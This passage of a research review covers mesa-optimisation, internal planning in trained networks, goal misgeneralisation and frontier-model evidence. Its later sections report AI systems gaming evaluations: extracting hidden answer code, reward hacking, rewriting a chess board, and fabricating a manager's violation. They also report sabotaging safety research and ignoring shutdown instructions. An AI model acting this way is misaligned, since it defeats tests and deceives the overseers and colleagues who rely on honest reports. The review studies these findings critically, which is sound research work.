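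This decomposition is standard mathematics, but it captures little of the original idea. Nearly every trained model is misaligned in this sense, including a slightly inaccurate classifier with no objective of its own. The program that learned to reach red things could have zero error, because the loss covers only mazes like those in training, where every door was red.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines a mesa-optimiser as a function that is close to an ideal agent, which combines curiosity with empowerment. Empowerment is high when an agent has many possible actions with predictable and different results. To measure closeness, the paper proposes converting the function and the ideal agent into reward functions and calculating the distance between them.

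The proposal has weak support. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds", and the evidence is a table matching six common instrumental goals with curiosity or empowerment, rather than measurements on trained networks. Kapelko also concludes that agency is likely to emerge in large models, partly because the ideal function is smooth. But empowerment is defined as a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions may not be smooth. For example, the larger of x and −x is |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero.

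The definition may also miss the cases that people worry about. A program that competently pursues red objects but doesn't try to explore or keep its options open could be far from the ideal agent. It would then not count as a mesa-optimiser even though it pursues the wrong goal.

### Which definitions allow a test

Researchers can already test for regression inside a transformer, because the definition predicts specific numbers at each layer. This definition also captures the least of the original concern, as we would expect from the trade-off between precision and generality. The 2019 definition captures much more of it, because if a network contains a search and an objective, we have reason to expect competent behaviour in new situations and some idea of what the network will aim for. But to apply that definition, researchers have to interpret the network's internal computation and agree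 on what counts as search.

MEG is a useful compromise if researchers measure it in situations that differ from training. In the original mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" predict the program's behaviour equally well, so both goals have the same MEG. Suppose researchers then put the program at forks, each with a blue door on one side and a red object on the other. If it goes to the red object 90 per cent of the time, its MEG for red objects is about 0.37.

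Its MEG for doors is also 0.37, because consistently avoiding something scores as high as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version that gives a negative score to a system that does worse than chance, so the score for doors becomes −0.37. A program that failed by going left or right at random would score about zero for both. The signed measure can therefore distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from ordinary failure, and a score near zero for red objects would count against the claim that the program learned to seek them.

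This test covers the difference between the objectives and how competently the program pursues its own, but it does not show whether the program searches. A simple rule such as "turn towards anything red" would get the same score. Researchers could block the direct path with a wall to see whether the program finds a way round, since a program following the simple rule would get stuck. A better set of heuristics might still get past the wall, so researchers would also need to look inside the network to establish that it searches.

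The test is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. Testers can list two possible goals for the maze program because they know that every door in training was red. For a language model, they would have to guess which of many possible goals fit its training equally well, then find situations where those goals lead to different actions.

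## Looking for optimisers inside small trained networks

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a network searches, so researchers have looked inside networks trained on simple tasks, where they can work out beforehand what a search would have to compute. They mostly use probes, ablations and interventions.

### What each method can prove

Imagine a maze program with two internal numbers, a and b. Both are positive when the red object is on the left and negative when it is on the right. The program turns left if a is positive and right otherwise, and no later step uses b.

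A probe is a small model trained to predict something about the world from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes for a given input. Probes are usually linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. A probe would read the direction of the red object equally well from a and from b, so a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the program uses it. A large probe might also work out the answer by itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes that see only the original input or are trained on a random network.

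Ablation removes part of a network, often by setting it to zero, and measures what gets worse. Setting b to zero changes nothing in the program, while setting a to zero makes it turn right every time. But damage doesn't show what the removed part did, since cutting the power would also stop the program from reaching anything. A part can also be in use even if removing it does no damage. If the program turned according to a + b, it would normally use both numbers but still work after losing either one.

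In a causal intervention, researchers set part of a network to a chosen value and check for a particular change in behaviour. For example, they could replace *a* with its value from a maze where the red object is on the other side, which should make the program turn the other way. Copying activations from one input to another is called activation patching. It gives stronger evidence than ablation because the behaviour has to change in the predicted direction. However, it does not explain how the program computed *a*, and the result may be meaningless if the new value never occurs in ordinary use.

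### Gradient steps inside a transformer

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) hypothesised that the network's layers do this by gradient descent on a loss built from the examples. Its transformers were trained directly on regression problems. A follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), used networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

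In their simplest task, each item in a sequence is a vector, and the next item is a fixed matrix times the current one, plus noise. The researchers drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so a network could not succeed by memorising one matrix and had to infer each sequence's matrix from the items so far.

In one dimension, the matrix is a single number. Suppose the sequence begins 8, 4, 2. A model that predicts the next item as Φ times the current one has the loss

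L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)².

Starting from Φ = 0, a gradient step of size 0.01 raises Φ by 0.01 × (8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 0.4. The prediction for the next item is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is closer to the right answer of 1 than the starting prediction of 0.

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can get the same answer without computing Φ. It multiplies the current item, 2, by each earlier item, 8 and 4, which gives 16 and 8. It then multiplies each product by the item that followed the earlier one, 4 and 2, and adds the results to get 16 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 80. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives 0.8 again. The calculation works for linear attention, a simplified version that omits the normalisation ordinary transformers apply to the weights.

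The layer can only do this if each item is stored together with the one before it, and ordinary input does not pair them this way. The construction therefore predicts that the early layers of a trained network will copy the previous item alongside each one. Linear probes recovered the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, so that good predictions required several past observations, the probes could also recover earlier items, as predicted.

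The match was closest in a network with a single layer of linear attention. After training, its weights had the predicted pattern, and its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. In networks with six such layers, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no drop in accuracy. However, von Oswald and colleagues had difficulty connecting this formula exactly to their theoretical construction.

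The next experiments used full transformers with seven layers. As the sequence got longer, the network's error fell in almost the same way as that of a seven-step optimiser, which had been tuned for its own best performance, not to imitate the network. This match is weaker evidence, because fitting a line by least squares is close to the best possible method for these tasks, so any network that predicts well will have similar errors.

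The networks' mistakes are more informative. The researchers gave trained networks a regression problem as a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … A network that pairs every item with its predecessor will learn from both the useful pair (x₁, y₁) and the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂). This should make the error rise briefly before it falls, which is what the researchers observed. Ordinary least squares showed the same brief rise when given the same overlapping pairs.

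The results establish that training can produce optimisation steps inside a small network, but this is less surprising than it sounds. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) review the old mathematical fact that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as linear attention over all its training examples. The equation also works in reverse, so one can describe any linear attention layer, even an untrained one, as taking gradient steps on some loss. Training contributed a useful loss here, the squared error of predictions about the current sequence.

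### Whether language models do the same

Von Oswald and colleagues looked for learned optimisers only in networks trained on synthetic sequences. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that some transformer can carry out gradient descent on a given task, but dispute the stronger claim that models trained on ordinary text learn from examples this way.

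Their first objection is that earlier experiments trained networks on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. The 2023 experiments partly answer this, since those networks learned only to predict the next item. But each network's training sequences all came from one family of mathematical systems, so they were far less varied than text from the internet.

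Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with those in the 2022 construction. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the construction's matrices would have to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices had far fewer entries close to zero. This rules out the construction as written, though LLaMA could still be doing the same calculation. A network that stores the same information in a rotated set of coordinates can do that calculation with matrices that contain hardly any zeros.

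Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so shuffling them makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output varied considerably, and more than the output of models trained on the examples with two common variants of gradient descent that do depend on order.

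Finally, they gave LLaMA examples in its prompt and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The two versions gave different answers and ranked different words as likely. Learning from the prompt was also more efficient. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of the language model itself, while the hypothesis concerns a small temporary model inside it. Shen and colleagues tried to test this version too, by fine-tuning a single matrix in a middle or late layer, and again found a gap. But they had to guess where the temporary model might be, because they could not feasibly check every subset of the weights. They conclude that the hypothesis remains open. Their results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent over the examples as a general account of in-context learning,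 but much weaker evidence against the idea that language models solve some optimisation problem as they read.

### Building the optimiser in

If networks benefit from solving regression problems internally, engineers can give them a layer that does it well. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that finds almost the best possible Φ at every position instead of taking one gradient step. For the sequence 8, 4, 2, the best value is (8 × 4 + 4 × 2)/(8² + 4²) = 0.5, which correctly predicts 1 as the next item. The layer also slightly penalises large values of Φ and can give less weight to older items.

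The largest MesaNet had about a billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of text. On average it predicted text as well as a transformer with the same overall design, and better than earlier networks that also have fixed-size memory. It was worse at finding facts given earlier in the prompt, averaging 41.8 per cent against the transformer's 52.3. The layer solves its equations in repeated steps, and a rule for stopping early cut these from 30 to about 9 on average with no loss of performance.

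MesaNet shows that internal regression is useful for modelling language, but not that ordinary language models perform it. It also weakens the argument that sensitivity to the order of examples counts against internal optimisation. A layer that gives less weight to older items still solves an optimisation problem, but its answer changes with the order of the examples.

The design reverses the usual picture of mesa-optimisation. People wrote the optimiser, and training determines the problem it solves by setting what each layer uses as inputs and targets. An engineer can therefore locate exactly where each internal objective is stored. However, the inputs and targets are unlabelled lists of numbers that differ widely between layers, so locating an objective does not tell us what it is about. The objectives also concern nothing outside the text, so they provide little evidence about a system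 that pursues goals in the world.

### Looking ahead in chess

Games are closer to the original worry, because a player has to choose actions for their later results. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. They found signs that it takes later moves into account as well as the next one.

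Their main method was activation patching. They took a chess puzzle with one winning move and changed the position slightly, for instance by shifting a piece, so that the move no longer won. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations at a single square with those from the changed one. If the network then gave the winning move a much lower probability, it must have been using information stored at that square.

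In the early layers, the important square was the one where the researchers had changed a piece, and in the last layers it was the destination of the winning move. In the middle layers, the destination of the player's following move also mattered in many puzzles, although no piece had moved there yet. For some puzzles, the researchers traced this to one attention head that carries information from that square back to the destination of the winning move.

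*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer puzzles. Patching the destination of the fifth move (counting both players' moves) had some effect in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the destination of the seventh move poorly, but better than probes on a random network did. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. When he disturbed the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it had represented both.

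This may not be a search, for two reasons. First, the effects depend heavily on the type of puzzle, such as whether the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved, so the network might have a collection of specialised tricks. Second, although probes found information about the opponent's later moves, patching found no significant direct role for it. A search that ignored the opponent's replies would play badly, so the network either accounts for them indirectly or recognises familiar winning patterns without working through them.

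Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that weaker networks fail to solve, which makes it less likely that the network solves them by simple pattern recognition. But the results come from positions where looking ahead helps most, and the network may do much less of it in an ordinary game.

### How a Sokoban network makes a plan

The most complete account of internal planning comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called the DRC on this game, without giving it a model of the rules or a search procedure. The DRC has a memory and goes through several rounds of computation before each move. It solves more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute before its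 first move, as one would expect of a planner.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether the network really plans. By their definition, a planner must form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let those evaluations influence its actions.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters each and used the activations for a single square, but they did far better than probes that used the original board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Changing the activations could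 make the network form and carry out a different plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They found that 59 of these are path channels, which record future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it down.

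Suppose a box is in row 1, column 1, and its target is in row 3, column 3. The network first raises values near the box and the target, such as those for "down" and "right" at the box's square, and for "right" at row 3, column 2, from where one push would put the box on the target.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. A kernel is a small set of weights that the network applies at every square. When "down" is active in row 1, one kernel raises "down" in row 2, where a box pushed down from row 1 would arrive. Another works backwards from the target and raises "right" at row 3, column 1, because "right" is active in column 2. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so that a path can turn. The forward and backward fragments meet at row 3, column 1, and form a complete route.

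If there is a wall at row 3, column 1, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels that lengthen a path backwards carry the negative value up the column until "down" is no longer active at the box. This removes the blocked route and leaves the one that goes right first. If both routes are open, the channels for different directions suppress one another and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes remained active.

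They tested this account by ablation. At each step they erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, which still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

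They also intervened on 10,000 moves to see whether they could make the network take a different action of their choice.

| What they changed | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Channels that collect the next action just before the output | 99.7 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Direction found by a probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Direction found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

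The highest figure is weak evidence of planning, because changing the last step before the output would redirect almost any network. The 86.3 per cent for box-movement channels is better evidence, since these channels also predict pushes many steps ahead. Agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the next action only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers included cases where the player was pushing one. Both kinds of channel work better than the directions found by probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes including channels that merely correlate with the plan.

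The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights of its plan-extension kernels by 1.4. This worked because the stronger kernels could sustain longer paths. The network's success on the larger level would be hard to explain if the account were wrong.

The detailed analysis covers one network, and 21 of its channels still have no clear interpretation. Automatic checks on four other separately trained networks found the same kinds of channels and kernels. This is good evidence that training reliably produces the algorithm in this design. However, the design makes this easier, because the network's memory is a grid that matches the board and the network repeats the same computation.

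### Planning ahead in language models

Language models sometimes prepare for words they have not yet written. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of the planned word, the line ended with a different word. When they inserted a representation of another word, the model often wrote a sensible line that led up to that word.

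This intervention shows that the model had chosen a destination and that this choice affected the words leading to it. It does not show a general planning algorithm like the one in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations like this one apply only to the prompts the researchers examined, while an explanation based on weights covers every input.

Later in 2025, Jatin Nainani and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. It completed the same kind of poem without choosing its rhyme in advance. On programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in other, very similar ones. A finding about one language model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same task.

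### Keeping the skill but changing the goal

Mesa-optimisation worries people because the inner objective might be the wrong one. None of the experiments described so far was designed to produce a wrong objective, but research on goal misgeneralisation is. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward in training was correct. It differs from reward hacking, in which the system scores well on a faulty reward.

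The best-known example is from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, and in training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a second game, an agent that had always found cheese near the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

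These agents resemble the program that learned to reach red things instead of doors. They show that a competent agent can pursue the wrong target even when it was trained on the right reward. In 2019 this was only a prediction. But the CoinRun experiment does not show that the agent has an internal objective, let alone that it searches for ways to achieve it, because a rule such as "move right and jump when something is in the way" would produce the same behaviour.

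The mistake became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. This suggests that the agent went to the wrong place mainly because nothing in training distinguished the two goals. A few such levels may not always be enough, though. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has the coin elsewhere, and an agent that always runs to the end gets a reward of 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on the others. Its average reward is 0.999, so training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible could produce this agent.

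In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training agents to minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1 on the exceptional levels, however rare they are, so it can't come close to minimising worst-case regret. The researchers proved a general version of this result and tested it in small gridworlds. Methods that look for levels with high regret reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always eliminate it.

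The approach requires some levels where the two goals conflict. In a maze, letting the cheese appear anywhere is enough to produce them. Developers of a general-purpose system would have to produce situations where pursuing the intended goal leads to different behaviour than pursuing alternatives they may not have thought of.

### Whether anyone has found a different objective

The original concept has two parts, an internal search and an objective that differs from the training objective. The strongest evidence for these parts comes from different networks.

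| Network | Does it optimise internally? | Have researchers located its objective? | Does the objective differ from the training objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers on synthetic sequences | Yes, in the simplest cases | Yes | Slightly, on a new kind of task |
| Chess network | Partly, since it looks ahead | No | Unknown |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| CoinRun agent | Unknown | No | Its behaviour suggests so |
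| Cheese-maze agent | Unknown | In part | Its behaviour suggests so |

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found both halves in the Sokoban network. They regard the values in the path channels as something like a learned estimate of how good each move is. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path channels do not take length into account. The network usually picks the shorter route only because a shorter path takes fewer rounds of computation to connect the box with the target. The researchers exploited this to make it pick the longer of two routes.

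This is a real difference between the training reward and what the path channels represent, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it benign. It concerns how the network comes to prefer short routes and does not suggest that the network has a different goal. In ordinary play, the network still prefers short routes and still pushes boxes onto targets as its designers intended.

The transformers trained on synthetic sequences come closer in one respect. Their internal loss suited the training sequences, where each item depends on the one before. On a list of separate regression examples, the same loss made them learn from pairs of unrelated items, so they optimised something slightly different from what the new task required. Researchers know both the objective and why it fails. But the objective only measures how well a line fits the items in the prompt, and the networks take no actions.

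The cheese maze is the closest case to finding a goal that guides action. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network trained on mazes of this kind and found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went. This is causal evidence that the network represents the intended goal, the cheese. They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the situation, but did not locate a similar representation of the unintended goal, the top right corner.

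The Sokoban network could be used to look for both halves at once. Researchers could train it on levels where every target lies on a blue tile, then test it on levels where the targets and the blue tiles are in different places. If it pushed boxes onto empty blue tiles, they could check where the backward paths begin. Paths that began at the blue tiles would show that the search had the wrong goal, and the evidence would be stronger if moving the starting activation from a blue tile to a target also sent the boxes to the target. If the paths still began at the real targets, something other than the search's goal would be at fault. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

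## What frontier AI systems have shown

Nobody has traced a frontier language model's computation as completely as researchers traced the Sokoban network's. Most evidence about frontier models therefore comes from what they do and write in pre-release tests, in ordinary use, and in experiments that retrain a model to see what changes.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat.

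| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide.

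METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as success clearly overstates what the model can do, but the usual rule of counting it as failure may understate it, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. The measurement shows that a frontier system's test score can differ greatly from the ability it is meant to measure. But it covers one model at one level of training, so it provides only one point on a curve of true value against optimisation pressure.

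### Rates of reward hacking

If a coding problem has no honest solution, any program that passes the tests must have got around them, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Anthropic reports results on such problems, and on similar tasks using a computer's graphical interface, in the system cards it publishes with its models. *Reward Hacking*, part of an independent digest of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these hacking rates.

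| Task | Instruction against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (per cent) | Claude Mythos Preview (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Impossible coding problems | Yes | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | No | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Yes | 31.6 | 3.8 |

The newer model hacked less in every condition. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer-use tasks when told not to, which may be noise, or the instruction may have drawn attention to the shortcut. Such figures can also contain mistakes, and Anthropic (2025) had to correct its numbers for impossible coding tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4.

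Hacking rates for successive models do not form a Goodhart curve either. The models differ in size, data and training method, so a change in the rate cannot be attributed to optimisation pressure. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of a model's work when it doesn't hack. To draw the curve, a developer would have to save copies of one model throughout training and have people grade each copy's work without relying on the training score.

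The rates also vary greatly between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, its rate was 4.1 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

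These tests give agents different opportunities to cheat and count different behaviors as cheating. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one of its cases, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, which many people would call carelessness rather than cheating.

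The three tests agree more on how models rank than on how often they cheat. Opus 5.5 is among the models that cheat least on all three, and versions of Grok and Gemini cheat most on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test. The tests therefore probably measure something in common, but none of them gives a rate that can be expected to hold elsewhere.

### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models can start to misbehave in unrelated ways after learning to hack rewards. They first taught a model about some hacks, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the hacks worked. Once the model had learned to hack, they tested it in situations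 unrelated to the coding tasks.

The hacking models also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, without being trained to. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow task leads to wider misbehaviour like this. The Anthropic team reduced it by preventing the hacks or by making safety training more varied. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompts that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

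Outsiders could not check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the design at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and the largest model showed hardly any.

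In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the synthetic documents misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of trials, averaged over six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which the model plays a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can fabricate a violation, and it did so in 65 per cent of trials. Its average misbehaviour rate on the other five tests was 2.4 per cent. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the model fabricated a violation in 39 per cent of trials.

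Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. However, someone replying in the comments on their post accepted that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to say much about it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, and used a version of the same tasks without loopholes as a control. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly every time. They misbehaved more across ten measures than models that never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, the models still hacked but scored about the same on those measures as the non-hackers.

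Jose and Stastny also plot misbehaviour against training steps, and it rises as hacking becomes established. Of these studies, this comes closest to a curve against optimisation pressure, but it measures misbehaviour in unrelated scenarios rather than the value of the code. The tests were wrong by design, so honest work could not earn the reward at any stage, and the experiment could not have shown true value rising with the proxy and then falling.

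### A goal, a persona or a habit

One explanation is that the model has learned a goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a trick that works in one environment can develop into a general pursuit of whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards. This explanation is the closest to mesa-optimisation, because the model would have acquired "get a high score" as its own objective.

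A second explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. A language model can write as many different characters. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) uses the name Persona Selection Model for the view that training selects the one users talk to. On this view, if a dishonest character would hack, rewarding hacking makes a dishonest character more likely in every conversation. A third possibility is that the model has only learned a habit of taking shortcuts, which spreads to situations like those in training.

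Inoculation prompting helps to separate these explanations. The reward is the same with and without the extra line in the prompt, and the models hack either way, but their wider misbehaviour differs. The line should matter if the effect of training depends on what hacking implies about the character who does it, but should make little difference if training simply instils a goal of scoring well or a habit of cheating.

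However, a model may still misbehave when its prompt contains a particular cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when it was a road trip.

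Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern after inoculation prompting. The inoculation prompt could later trigger misbehaviour, and so could harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. These models learned by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over fully to the Anthropic study. Still, it suggests that inoculation can tie misbehaviour to a context instead of removing it. That is equally consistent with a habit and with a persona that appears only in certain contexts.

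Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments complicates the persona reading. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than the models without this training, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of hacking is thus a poor guide to how hacking will change it.

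The documents did work when they linked hacking with particular ethical stances that the model had not already associated with it. Models that learned to hack then adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behaviour. This favours explanations based on association over those based on a learned desire for reward, but only for the models they tested.

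A more direct experiment would give a hacking model two kinds of scenario, one where a harmless trick raises a visible score and one where the model could hurt somebody without affecting any score. If the model has learned to pursue scores, it should misbehave only in the first kind, but if it has adopted a dishonest persona, it should misbehave in both. If it has picked up a habit, it should misbehave mainly in tasks that resemble its training tasks. The trading test can't separate these explanations, because framing a colleague both causes harm and increases the AI programme's returns.

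None of these studies looked for a search process or a represented objective inside the model, so they provide no evidence of mesa-optimisation in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if the first explanation is right.

### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned over a hundred signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange.

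Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming has been making similar mistakes. The first is relying on anecdotes. In a well-known one, GPT-4 supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing or inadequate controls. In a study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and it did, as we would expect from a model that simply follows instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the chess study's main finding for one OpenAI model, o3, which tried to rewrite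 the board in 74 per cent of games.

Their third criticism is the lack of a theory of how models settle conflicting instructions. Suppose a model is told to finish its task at all costs but also to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. Researchers may report this as resistance to human control. An experiment in which a model wavered between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend would have the same structure, but nobody would be alarmed. Without a theory of how models settle such conflicts, the shutdown result may seem alarming only because of the story around it.

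Finally, they criticise descriptions that attribute human mental states to models, such as saying that a model "pretends". Pretending requires a real identity behind the false one, and it is unclear whether a system that can play any role has one. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown that he is willing to hurt anyone.

Summerfield and colleagues respond to several possible objections. One is that a single case is enough when we are worried about the worst that could happen. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can't tell which until we see whether it happens again. Their answer holds for claims about tendencies, but one well-documented case does refute a claim that something never happens. They concede that AI improves so quickly that waiting for every control experiment has drawbacks, but they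 reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. Developers can take precautions on weak evidence without describing it as strong.

Later studies have used better controls. Jose and Stastny compared models that hacked with models trained on tasks without loopholes, used four or five runs per condition, and tested whether the differences could be due to chance. Golechha and colleagues corrected earlier tests that had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time in their study of tempting shortcuts.

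The scenarios have changed less, and both studies of reward hacking use a test adapted from an earlier blackmail experiment. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the original because its story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The finding that the model fabricated a violation in 65 per cent of trials is likewise better evidence of how training changed its response to one story than of what it would do at a real firm.

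### What an incident leaves open

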